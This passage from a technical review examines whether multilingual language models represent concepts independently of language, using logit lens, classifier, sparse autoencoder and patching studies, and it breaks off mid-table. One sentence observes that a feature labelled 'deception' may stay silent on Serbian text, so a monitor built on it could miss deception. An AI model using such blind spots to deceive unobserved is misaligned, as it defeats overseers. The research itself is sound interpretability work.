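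They also compared ten checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in its training) for OLMo-2 and Apertus, from 210 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens. To exclude narrow leads, they counted a pivot only if the wrong language had a probability of at least 0.6. In OLMo-2, dominance measured by the classifier was already high at the first checkpoint, while dominance measured by the lens took the first 20–30% of training to settle. Pivots were rare under the classifier, but moderately common and slowly increasing under the lens. In Apertus, the results from both methods changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of training, after which dominance in the late layers reached about 0.9.

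Agreement between the two methods stayed low throughout training and was lowest for Apertus, even though both methods give English little probability in the finished Apertus. This is possible because two methods can both rule out English for a hidden state and still assign it to different languages.

### Whether the geometric classifier measures language

Script, punctuation and tokenization vary with language, so a classifier could be picking up any of them. Bayazit and colleagues respond that their results are stable across subjects such as science and the arts. That rules out subject matter as the explanation, but Hindi's script and tokenization stay the same whatever the subject. Their results also changed little when they added six languages with overlapping scripts or families, such as Marathi and Ukrainian, which is somewhat more relevant. A direct test would be to write the same Hindi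 sentences in Latin letters and check whether the classifier still recognized them as Hindi.

The original study by Shani and Basirat raises a concern about the measuring method. They tested mGPT and a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM on 100 parallel sentences in each of nine languages. In BLOOM's middle layers, the classifier assigned 5–35% of other languages' tokens to Hindi and only 1–3% to English, although English makes up about 30% of the training text. Shani and Basirat suggest that the Hindi result may reflect the Devanagari script, Hindi punctuation, or a tokenizer that splits Hindi into many pieces, rather than Hindi being the model's latent language. The tokens that the classifier most confidently assigned to a foreign language were mostly punctuation and names. Between English and French, the nouns among them were largely cognates and loanwords, such as "club".

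Shani and Basirat found no dominant language and concluded that the middle layers form a shared space. Their main evidence is a score for each language, the average probability that the classifier gives it on text in the other eight. In the middle layers, most of these scores are around 0.1. But a classifier that could not distinguish the languages would give each one 1/9, or about 0.11. So the scores could mean either that the languages share a space or that the classifier lacks the information to tell them apart. The second explanation isn't fully supported, because when they counted only the best match for each token, the largest share of each language's tokens still went to that language.

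The compression step could remove the information. The classifier keeps only the directions in which hidden states vary most, enough to cover 98% of the total variance. In the earlier toy example, each hidden state had one number for the concept, one for language and one for everything else. Suppose that across many tokens their variances are 4, 0.49 and 100, with the language number at +0.7 for English and −0.7 for Chinese. The concept number and the third number together cover 99.5% of the variance, so the compression drops the language number, even though it separates the two languages perfectly.

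Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found this in real models. They tested 21 models from five families, using the same 98% rule. Wherever the Gaussian mixture showed strong mixing between languages, the rule kept only two of the 1,024 to 5,120 directions at the layer where mixing peaked. These cases include the size of BLOOM that Shani and Basirat used. Holmström and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to identify which of ten languages a sentence was in. In the layers with strong mixing, the classifier did no better than chance on the directions kept by the compression, but was 96–99% accurate on the discarded ones.

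None of their 21 models is among the 12 that Bayazit and colleagues studied, so the problem may affect only part of that comparison, or none of it. It can't explain the results for OLMo-2, whose confident assignments are possible only if the compression preserves language information. But the low-dominance layers in Llama-2, Aya-23 and Apertus could mean either that languages mix there or that the compression has discarded the information that separates them. Reporting how many directions remain at each layer would help distinguish these explanations.

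The mixing is probably real in many models, because it also appears in a measure that skips the compression. This measure, interlingual local overlap, is based on how often a token's five nearest neighbours in the full hidden state come from other languages. It runs from 0 for complete separation to 1 for complete sharing. Holmström and colleagues measured peaks of 0.63 in Qwen3-8B and 0.70 in SmolLM3-3B, both trained on several languages, and 0.15 in OPT-6.7B, trained almost entirely on English. The measure also predicted how well models fine-tuned on English tasks did the same tasks in other languages, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the 21 models. The correlation held when they controlled for model size and family, though it does not show that sharing causes the transfer. High overlap counts against hypothesis D, but it doesn't show whether the shared region lies closer to English.

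### English and Chinese in an audio model

If the English reading came only from English-heavy token vectors, a model with another strong language should give a different mix. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example from Qwen3-Omni, a Chinese-developed model that converts sound into vectors and feeds them into a 48-layer language model. They applied the ordinary logit lens at the audio positions in layers 17 to 38 and recorded the top token for each layer and position. Over 948 clips, 52.6% of the recognizable top words were English, 38.5% were Chinese, and no other language exceeded 4.3%.

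The written prompts were all in English, so an English pivot would not predict Chinese words. For a clip of music, the lens gave the English "music", the Chinese "yīnyuè" and the Spanish "música", among others. These words come from more than one hidden state, since only one token can rank first at a given layer and position. They show that the most readable language changes across layers and positions while the concept stays the same.

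The Chinese words appeared more often on clips that matched their meaning, so they are not just common tokens. "Yīnyuè" ("music") ranked first at least once in 30% of the music clips but in only 6% of the others, and Chinese words for birds were 9 to 20 times as frequent on birdsong as elsewhere. In a check on ten clips, the answer concept made up 1% to 34% of the readings, while unrelated words such as "banana" made up 0.12%.

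The overall percentages are harder to interpret. In the clips that Fan and colleagues examined, only 4–30% of audio positions carried the relevant concept, so the 38.5% includes many words that may be noise. The audio also comes before the written question, and each position can draw only on earlier ones, so in a clip of birdsong the model may have received little or no English before the positions where the lens is applied. A low share for Korean or Arabic could be due to the vocabulary having few whole words in those languages.

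Even so, the mixture fits a concept space better than an English pivot. In the toy example, the sign of a small language component decides whether "flower" or "花" scores higher. A model whose hidden states lie near the boundary between the two would produce such a mixture of English and Chinese. But two languages dominate, so the space doesn't look equally close to all languages. Hypothesis C is the closest match of the four, except that two languages are favoured instead of one.

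### Results that hold under more than one method

Llama-2 shows more English than Apertus under both the logit lens and the classifier. A fault in one method would not easily produce the same difference in both, so the difference probably reflects something in the models. However, the two models differ in too many ways to identify the cause. The evidence for mixing in the middle layers is also fairly good, since both the classifier and the nearest-neighbour measure show it. OLMo-2 is an exception under the classifier, and nobody has reported the neighbour measure for it.

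The measured amount of English depends on whether the researcher decodes words or compares hidden states, whether the lens has a correction, and which tokens count as the start of an answer. The layer at which the target language replaces English also depends on the method. A figure such as "the middle layers are 60% English" therefore reflects both the model and the measuring method, and no one can yet say how much of it is due to each.

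None of these methods supports the stronger claim that Llama-2 converts content into English words and works on those. They show what a hidden state resembles or could be decoded into, but a state can resemble English without later layers using that resemblance. Interventions that change hidden states, by contrast, show which parts of a state affect the answer.

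## Do single features respond to the same meaning in different languages?

The logit lens and the geometric classifier each assign one language to a whole hidden state. A sparse autoencoder splits the state into features, so researchers can test how each feature responds to text in different languages and scripts.

### One bridge in several languages

The best-known language-independent feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found it in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet by training sparse autoencoders on hidden states from halfway through the model. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. The bridge feature's strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, and it activates more weakly on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

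Anthropic's researchers tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature in other languages with the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In all six, it had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary. The Japanese article spells out the English name in Japanese characters, but the Russian one translates it, so similar sound or spelling can't explain all six results. The feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from text, so Anthropic described such features as multimodal as well as multilingual. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its highest observed activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

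Six sentences about one famous landmark are a small test, and they address only one of two properties a language-independent feature should have. Templeton and colleagues call these properties specificity (when the feature is active, the concept is present) and sensitivity (when the concept is present, the feature is active). They measured specificity by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations, but they had no rigorous way to measure sensitivity. A feature that responds to the bridge in Greek Wikipedia might still miss many other Greek sentences about it.

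### Grammar shared across 23 languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues looked for features that track number, gender and tense. Languages apply these categories differently, so it is less obvious that they would share these features than that they would share one for a landmark. The word for "bridge" is feminine in German and masculine in French, so a masculine-gender feature that works in both languages has to track the word's grammatical gender rather than the object it names.

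The study used Llama-3-8B, whose training text is over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. The test sentences covered the same 23 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Turkish, and came from a collection in which linguists have annotated each word's grammar.

For each concept in each language, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states and predicts whether, for example, the text contains a past tense. The probes read layer 16, the middle of the model. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to each probe's prediction:

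$$\text{effect}_i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\,(a_i' - a_i)$$

Here $m$ is the probe's score, $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ on the original input, and $a_i'$ is its activation on a comparison input. Multiplying the slope of the score by the change in the feature's activation approximates activation patching without a separate run of the model for every feature. In practice, they added up slopes at several points between the two activations to make the estimate more accurate.

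They kept the 32 features with the largest effects for each concept and language, and measured the overlap between languages with the Jaccard similarity,

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which divides the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap reached 50% for some concepts. For two languages, that would mean sharing about 21 of the 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. The English-heavy Llama-3 and the more balanced Aya-23 showed largely similar overlap.

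Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated features by removing their contribution from the hidden state. When they removed every feature that ranked in the top 32 for at least two languages, the accuracy of the Llama-3 probes fell to 61% on average, which they describe as near chance. A feature could meet this threshold if only two closely related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, shared it. But removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered accuracy almost as much, to 64%. So a small group of widely shared features carried most of the information that the probes used.

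A probe can use information that the model itself ignores, so the researchers also changed features while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They fixed one feature at an unusually high or low value to turn, for example, a present-tense sentence into a past-tense one. This often worked and rarely changed other grammatical properties, but it usually failed for some concepts, and the researchers had to tune the strength for each concept and language. Some features that the probes relied on heavily seemed to have little effect on the translations. The gender examples used names such as Lukas and Hannah, whose grammatical gender matches the person's, so they don't show that the models use a shared feature for arbitrary genders, such as that of the word for "bridge".

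### What an English-trained dictionary can miss

Brinkmann and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 250 million tokens of mostly English text. To test the Llama-3 autoencoder on other languages, they replaced the model's hidden states with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text. A score of 1 means the predictions were no worse, and 0 means they were as bad as if the hidden states had been deleted. The autoencoder scored 0.93 on English and French, 0.85 on Turkish and 0.81 on Chinese, so it leaves out more of what the model uses to process Chinese than it does for the other languages.

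A toy example shows how such a dictionary can hide a shared concept. Suppose a hidden state has one number for the concept of a flower and one for language, positive for English and negative for Chinese. English text about a flower gives $(1,\ 0.5)$ and Chinese text gives $(1,\ -0.5)$. An autoencoder computes the activation of a feature as

$$a = \max(0,\ w \cdot h - \theta)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is the direction that the feature looks for and $\theta$ is a threshold. An autoencoder that sees only English never encounters the concept without the English component, so it may learn $w = (1,\ 0.5)$ with a threshold of 1. The English text then scores 1.25 and activates the feature at 0.25. The Chinese text scores 0.75 and doesn't activate it at all. The model represents the flower equally strongly in both languages, but the dictionary makes the feature look specific to English.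 Training on both languages could give the direction $(1,\ 0)$, which scores 1 in either.

An English-only dictionary can also make languages look more alike than they are. The language component hardly changes across English text, so an autoencoder trained only on English is unlikely to learn a feature for it. It is also unlikely to learn features for anything found only in Chinese. Differences that the dictionary has no features for can't lower the measured overlap. The overlap that Brinkmann and colleagues report could therefore be too low or too high.

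*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that training autoencoders only on English weakens both the features that languages share and the rarer ones specific to a language. The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B into writing in a chosen language, using autoencoders of the same design trained on either English Wikipedia or Wikipedia in many languages. With Gemma, the multilingual autoencoders made the model more likely to use the chosen language and improved its translations and summaries. The gains with Llama were smaller. This is indirect evidence about shared features, because the experiments measure how useful the autoencoders are for steering, not how many shared features the English-only ones miss.

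### Picking out the features of one language

Finding language-specific features requires a rule for deciding which ones count. A common rule, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024 under the name language activation probability entropy (LAPE), starts with the fraction of tokens in each language $\ell$ that activate a feature, $p_\ell$. Dividing by the sum over languages gives shares that add up to 1:

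$$q_\ell = \frac{p_\ell}{\sum_{k} p_k}$$

The entropy of these shares, calculated the same way as for the logit lens's token probabilities, measures how evenly the feature responds across languages. With only English and French, a feature that is active on 20% of the tokens in each language has shares of 0.5 and 0.5, and an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum. A feature that is active on 2% of English tokens and 18% of French ones has shares of 0.1 and 0.9, and an entropy of 0.47 bits. With a cutoff of 0.5, the rule would select the second feature as French and discard the first. Low entropy doesn't explain why a feature is more active on French. The feature could respond to the language itself, or just to accented letters.

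Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, use another rule: they keep the features that are active in each of 100 sentences in a language, then discard those that are also active in every one of 100 sequences of random tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, this left fewer than five features per language. Removing the top two in a layer made the model worse at predicting text in that language but hardly affected other languages, and the damage was generally greater in later layers. Removing the English features, however, had almost no effect.

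Wong and colleagues call the discarded features "language-agnostic", but a random string of tokens has no meaning that languages could share. Many of these features respond to punctuation, whitespace or patterns of symbols. A feature can therefore be active in every language without being language-independent in the way the Golden Gate Bridge feature is, because that feature responds to a particular meaning.

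### Hindi in Latin letters and Serbian in two alphabets

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, used the entropy rule to test whether language-specific features follow the language or its script. They took professionally translated sentences in languages such as Hindi and Chinese and used a program to rewrite them in Latin letters, keeping the words and their order the same. A feature that follows Hindi rather than its script should be on the list of language-specific features for both versions.

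In Llama-3.2-1B, most of the neurons and sparse autoencoder features listed for a language's native script were not listed for its romanized text. The Jaccard similarity between the two lists was typically below 0.3. Similarity between romanized text and English was close to zero, so writing Hindi in Latin letters did not make its list resemble the English one. Removing the accents from romanized Hindi produced another largely separate list. Shuffling the words within sentences had less effect, and the similarity often stayed above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean. Verma and colleagues conclude that multilingual models organize their representations around surface form and do not merge them into a single interlingua.

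Romanizing Hindi changes the script but also makes the text unfamiliar to the model, because people who write Hindi in Latin letters rarely use the spellings that a transliteration program produces. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) avoids this problem by using Serbian, which its speakers commonly write in both Latin and Cyrillic. Converting between the two is nearly letter for letter and leaves the meaning unchanged.

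Karne compared 30 sentences across five Gemma 3 models, using every feature active at the last token, not just those tied to a language. The sets of active features for the same sentence in the two alphabets had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Rewording a sentence in the same alphabet gave about 0.54, so changing the alphabet altered the active features slightly less than changing the wording. The similarity across alphabets rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

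A larger study by the same author, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), separates the effects of script, wording, language and meaning. It uses 300 sentences, with paraphrases that native speakers checked, and averages the results over all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B:

| Texts compared | What differs | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic | Script | 0.73 |
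| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, wording and language | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and meaning | 0.13 |

The gap between the last two rows is the best evidence that features respond to shared meaning, because the sentences in the fourth row have little in common except their meaning. If each sentence activated 15 features, a similarity of 0.39 would mean that a pair shared about eight, compared with three or four for unrelated sentences. The similarity peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Many sentences probably end in a full stop, which is the same in English and Russian, but this is also true of the unrelated sentences, so it can't explain the gap. The similarity of 0.50 for Serbian and Russian may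 be higher than for most language pairs because the two languages are closely related.

### Labels that fail outside English

Shared features may still respond unevenly across languages. Researchers can't inspect millions of features by hand, so they usually have a language model write a short label for each feature based on the passages that activate it most strongly. Karne tested whether these labels hold for Serbian text, which is in effect a test of the sensitivity that Templeton and colleagues could not measure.

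The test used features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had labels describing a subject or meaning. If the label is right, the feature should also be active for the same sentence in Serbian. The features were inactive for the Serbian version up to four times as often as for an English paraphrase, and the gap widened in later layers. They were also inactive for Serbian in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as for the same words in Latin script.

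Karne notes that the factor of four is an upper bound, because every feature was selected for responding to the English original, which makes it more likely to respond to an English paraphrase. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this problem. Karne attributes the misses to how much of each language and script the model saw in training. The dictionary could also be responsible, as in the flower example, where the model represented the concept but the feature stayed inactive. Either way, a feature labeled "deception" could fail to respond to deception in Serbian, and someone using it to monitor a model couldn't tell that from the label.

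### The same layers but different features

Brinkmann and colleagues found extensive sharing, while Verma and colleagues found that a change of script replaces most of the features they studied. Layer depth doesn't explain the difference, because Verma and colleagues checked every layer of Llama-3.2-1B and found low similarity between native and romanized text even in the middle layers, where one might expect the most sharing. For neurons, the similarity rose only to about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16, and for autoencoder features it stayed low throughout.

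Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, also found language information at every depth of that model. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and compared each sentence's average hidden state with the average for each language. In layers 1, 8 and 16, 98–99% of sentences were closest to their own language's average. Sentences that are identical in Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("this document will be published this week"), fell between the two groups, but closer to Spanish from layer 4 onwards.

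This test doesn't support Martins and Dunn's conclusion that language outweighs content in every layer. Suppose the averages for French and Spanish are $(0,\ 1)$ and $(0,\ -1)$, where the first number represents content and the second represents language. A French sentence at $(10,\ 1)$ is still closer to the French average, even though its content component is ten times as large as its language component. Averaging over many sentences cancels out their content, so a small but consistent language component is enough to sort nearly all of them correctly by language. The results show that language information persists in the middle layers, but not that shared content is missing from them.

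Findings that features are shared across languages conflict with findings that they depend on script mainly because the studies count different features. Verma and colleagues use an entropy rule to discard features that respond evenly across languages before making their comparison. Brinkmann and colleagues select features for their effect on grammatical probes, and Karne includes every active feature. Suppose a Hindi sentence in its native script activates 16 features for its meaning and four language-specific ones, and the romanized version activates the same 16 and four different language-specific ones. The two versions share 16 of the 24 active features, a similarity of 0.67, but none of the eight language-specific ones. The lack of overlap among those eight is not evidence that the model processes the meaning separately in each script.

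That example holds only if the features for meaning stay active when text is romanized, and none of these studies counted all the active features in native and romanized Hindi. Verma and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that they do. Larger models understood romanized text better even though the separation persisted, which would be surprising if the two scripts shared nothing. They also found that, among the features they selected, the ones that stay the same when the surface form changes have the most effect on the text a model generates.

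Shared features count against hypothesis D (separate processing), but many of them are compatible with an English pivot. If the model first turned every sentence into English words, a feature for the English name of the bridge would respond to Greek and Korean too. Grammatical gender is harder to explain this way, because English nouns have no gender and a translation into English words would lose the fact that "bridge" is masculine in French. The gender feature that Brinkmann and colleagues found across 15 languages suggests that the middle layers keep more information than an English translation would, though the model could also have carried the gender forward from the input words.

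## Can the concept be changed while the output language stays the same?

It can, at least for single words and simple facts. When researchers inserted the concept of a book into a prompt about a lemon, with Chinese as the output language, the model produced the Chinese word for "book". They have also changed the language while keeping the concept. These experiments are good evidence against hypothesis D, that a model processes each language separately, but they don't settle whether the shared content is English, close to English or neutral.

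### Decoding and intervening

The logit lens, the geometric classifier and lists of active features show what a researcher can read from a hidden state, but later layers may not use some of that information.

Activation patching tests what those layers use. *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* notes that patching also has the advantage of not depending on how closely a hidden state resembles the token vectors. Patching copies the whole state, including the parts that barely affect the lens's output.

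Patching has weaknesses too. Copying a whole vector doesn't show which part of it mattered, and it mixes two prompts in a way that never happens in normal use. Patching also shows where information is available, which may not be where the model computed it.

### From lemon to book by way of "limone"

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran two translation prompts through Llama-2-7B, one from German to Italian and one from French to Chinese. Each lists five solved translations and then an unsolved one. If the words are "book" and "lemon", the two prompts end like this:

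```
Deutsch: "Buch" - Italiano: "
Français: "citron" - 中文: "
```

The researchers took the hidden state at the final quotation mark of the German–Italian prompt after a given layer and put it in the same place in the French–Chinese prompt. The remaining layers then ran as usual. They repeated this for each of the model's 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, using 200 pairs of prompts.

They scored the answers as Wendler and colleagues had, but also accepted synonyms from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, so "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" all counted as correct French words for "shop". They excluded pairs of words that could start with the same token.

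| Layer of the copied state | Answer | Concept comes from | Language comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | French–Chinese prompt | French–Chinese prompt |
| 12–16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) | French–Chinese prompt | German–Italian prompt |
| 17–31 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) | German–Italian prompt | German–Italian prompt |

In layers 0–11, the copied state makes no difference. The quotation mark seems to hold only a marker for where the translation goes. To check this, Dumas and colleagues copied the state in these layers from a prompt with the same layout that paired random words in random languages. The French–Chinese prompt still produced the right answer.

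When the state is copied at layers 12–16, the answer is "limone", which is not the correct answer to either prompt. The copied state must already specify Italian but not yet the concept of a book. The later layers still use attention to get the concept of a lemon from the French word "citron", and then express it in Italian. From about layer 17, the copied state also specifies the concept of a book, and the answer becomes "libro".

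Llama-2-7B therefore determines the output language a few layers before the concept. The "limone" stage is weaker in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, which suggests the two steps overlap more in those models.

### Averaging a concept over languages

The opposite combination, a book in Chinese, never appears in this experiment, because by the layer where the quotation mark's hidden state encodes the concept of a book, it also encodes Italian as the output language. To produce this combination, Dumas and colleagues patched the word being translated instead. They replaced the hidden state at the last token of "citron" with the one from "Buch", at a chosen layer and every later one. When the replacement began anywhere from layer 0 to 15, the model gave 书 ("book" in Chinese) a very high probability. When it began later, the answer was still "lemon", because the final quotation mark was no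 longer taking information from the word's position.

This changes the concept without changing the output language, but it doesn't show how the model stores the two. One possibility is that a hidden state has a separate part for each:

$$z_{C^\ell} = z_C + z_\ell, \qquad z_C \in U, \quad z_\ell \in U^{\perp}$$

Here $z_{C^\ell}$ is the representation of concept $C$ expressed in language $\ell$. $U$ is a subspace (a set of directions) that holds concepts, and $U^{\perp}$ contains every direction at right angles to it. Changing the language part $z_\ell$ therefore leaves the concept part $z_C$ unchanged.

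Alternatively, concept and language could be entangled. "Buch" would then produce a specifically German representation of a book, and the model would need a separate translation circuit for each pair of languages. A German-to-Chinese circuit would also turn "Buch" into 书, so the swap alone can't rule out entanglement.

Dumas and colleagues therefore took the hidden states for one concept from $k$ prompts in different languages and patched in their average. If the two parts are independent,

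$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{C^{\ell_i}} = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

The concept part is the same in every language, so it survives the averaging, while the language parts blur together.

A toy example with two numbers per hidden state shows why entanglement should give a different result. In both layouts below, the second number is positive for German and negative for Russian:

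| Layout | Book in German | Book in Russian | Average for book | Lemon in German | Lemon in Russian | Average for lemon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (2, 0) | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−2, 0) |
| Entangled | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) | (0, 0) | (−2, 1) | (2, −1) | (0, 0) |

In the entangled layout, a positive first number means "book" in German but "lemon" in Russian. A model could still tell all four states apart by checking the language first. But "book" and "lemon" have the same average across the two languages, so averaging removes the information about the concept.

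In the main test, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states from prompts that translated from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into five different languages. Patching this average into the French–Chinese prompt made the correct Chinese word more likely than patching in the state from a single German prompt. They plot this gain but don't state its size. They found the same improvement in Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5-7B and Aya-23-8B.

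The improvement from averaging is better evidence that concepts are independent of language than if the model had only still been able to recover the answer. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so an average of five unrelated vectors still contains a weakened copy of each. A model whose concepts are entangled with language might recover the answer from one of these copies, but it is harder to see why a weakened copy would work better than the original.

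However, a model that pivots through English would also pass this test. If it converted the German, Dutch and Russian words into the English word "book", their average would still represent "book". The result therefore fits hypotheses A, B and C.

Dumas and colleagues also tested whether a model could define an averaged concept, which takes many tokens instead of one. Their prompt lists words with definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and ends with a word to define. When they replaced that word's hidden states with the average for another concept, the model defined the new concept. They tested 200 words for things that can be pictured, and used a separate language model to measure how similar each definition was to reference definitions. Definitions from averaged states scored about as well as or better than those from ordinary prompts, and slightly better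 than those from a word in a single foreign language.

### Noise as an explanation

Dumas and colleagues tested whether the gain came from averaging out noise from individual prompts, such as which solved examples came before the word. They averaged the states for the same word over five German–Italian prompts with different examples and found no gain, so differences between prompts don't explain the result.

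They suggest that averaging over languages works like a majority vote, because the model may correctly interpret a word in other languages even if it misinterprets it in one. For example, the German "Schloss" means both "castle" and "lock", but the Spanish "castillo" means only "castle", so averaging the two would favour the meaning "castle". This is still noise removal, but it can only work if the concept has a similar representation in each language.

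The control is incomplete because Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer. The average therefore included the state for 书 itself, which could have made that word easier to produce. The definition test avoids this problem for French and English because neither was a source language.

Averages can also help for reasons unrelated to concepts. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used hidden states from successful translations to repair failed ones by Gemma-3-4B. Near the end of the model, an average over many different sentences worked better than the state from the matching sentence, by 4.81 points on chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a 0–100 scale. The average keeps only what the sentences share, such as the instruction to write in English. A second measure of translation quality didn't confirm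 the gain, so Qian and Scherrer think the average improved wording rather than meaning.

A shared instruction probably does not explain the word-translation result, because averaging the five German–Italian control prompts brought no gain, even though they had more in common than the prompts in different languages.

These tests cover only simple concepts that many languages have words for. Dumas and colleagues did not study words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature in the woods. Concept and language may be harder to separate for words like this.

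### Three swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Swapping individual features gives finer control than copying a whole hidden state. Lindsey and colleagues swapped features to test the circuit they had traced for producing the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

In the French prompt, the model joins the pieces of "contraire" and activates language-independent features for antonyms, while the word "petit" activates features for small size. Together these activate features that promote words for "large". Other features track the language, responding to cues such as an opening quotation mark in French text. These combine with the features for "large" to produce "grand". The model processes the English and Chinese prompts in much the same way.

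The circuits contain 27 features that the researchers classed as multilingual, and 20 of them were active in all three prompts. But only 10 had enough influence on the answer to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three. Most of these features are therefore shared across the languages, but their influence differs from one language to another. Lindsey and colleagues also found shared middle-layer features in a broader comparison of translated paragraphs.

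They then replaced each of the three parts of the computation in turn:

| Part | Where the swap takes place | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Final position, middle layers | Synonym features for antonym features | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | The word for "small", early layers | Heat features for size features | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
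| Language | Final position, first few layers | Another language's features for the original ones | The same answer in the new language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but worked in French and Chinese too. Swapping the operation also weakened the features for "large" and left earlier features unchanged, as expected from the traced circuit.

To swap the operation, Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their activation in an ordinary synonym prompt. The answer changed only at about four times the ordinary activation. An intervention this strong could bypass the model's usual process and force out a word. That is less likely because the model produced a suitable synonym in each language, not just any word related to smallness, and the answer changed at a similar strength in all three.

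One possible reason for the high strength is that the feature dictionary captures only part of the model's activity. Any antonym signal outside the selected features would remain after the swap, and the synonym features would have to overcome it.

The method also can't trace an important step, because it takes attention patterns as given. The antonym features seem to help turn "small" into "large" by changing which earlier positions the model attends to. Lindsey and colleagues call this case a kind of counterexample that exposes a weakness in their approach. The swaps show that the antonym features affect the answer, but the diagram doesn't show how.

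The researchers also chose this example from their successes. Their tracing gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They consider changes in the model's output the best check, because the swapping procedure itself guarantees some of the changes in other features.

Like the averaging result, the swaps are evidence against separate processing but are consistent with an English pivot. If the model converted "petit" into "small", replacing English "small" features with English "hot" features would also work. The swaps of operation and operand also took their features only from English prompts. Repeating them with French and Chinese features and comparing the strength required would test whether the space is neutral (hypothesis B) or closer to English (C). In the circuit, the features for "large" often connect more directly to English words than to words in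 other languages, which is a sign that English is the default output language.

### Whether the language or the content comes first

In the word-translation experiment, Llama-2-7B fixed the output language before the concept. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, report a different order for factual questions. In "The capital of France is", the subject is France, the relation is "capital of" and the answer is Paris. The researchers copied the final hidden state of an English prompt into another prompt and looked for layers where the answer mixed the two:

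| English prompt that supplies the state | Prompt that receives it | Mixed answer | What the state contains at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | Berlin | The relation, but not the answer |
| France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es | Berlin, in English | The relation and the language, but not the answer |
| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es | París, in Spanish | The relation, but not the language |

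The Spanish prompts are requests for the capital of Germany and the official language of France. In the last row, the content of the question changes while the answer stays in Spanish. Dumas and colleagues found the same kind of separation between content and language for single words.

This mixed answer appeared in the middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM, two multilingual models that, like Llama, process the prompt and the answer in a single stack of layers. In both, the relation reached the final position first, then the language, then the answer. The third model, mT5, has separate stacks for processing the input and producing the output, and in its output stack the relation and language arrived at about the same layers. Fierro and colleagues suggest that this stack doesn't need to collect information in stages because each of its layers can draw on the fully processed input.

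Fierro and colleagues contrast the order they found with that of the word-translation study, but the two studies compare language with different kinds of content. In translation, the output language is part of the task and the concept is the answer. In a factual question, the relation is part of the task. Both studies find that the model determines the task and the output language before the answer. The new finding is that the relation, which is part of the content, can come before the language.

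Qian and Scherrer found two language stages, one before the content and one after it. They looked for passages that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the final hidden state from the good run into the bad one. They then repeated this with states from unrelated sentences and with averaged states. If only the state from the right sentence helps, it must carry content, but if every copied state has the same effect, that effect can't depend on the content of a particular sentence.

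In Gemma-3-4B, patching had little effect before layer 15. By layer 16, states from prompts that asked for English switched most outputs to English, whether or not they came from the right sentence. Content took effect one layer later. On reading-comprehension questions with four options, patching in the state from the same question in a language where the model had answered correctly raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. States from other questions left accuracy near chance. Distinctions between closely related languages, such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, emerged only around layer 24. Two other models showed the same order:

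| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content | Choice between related languages |
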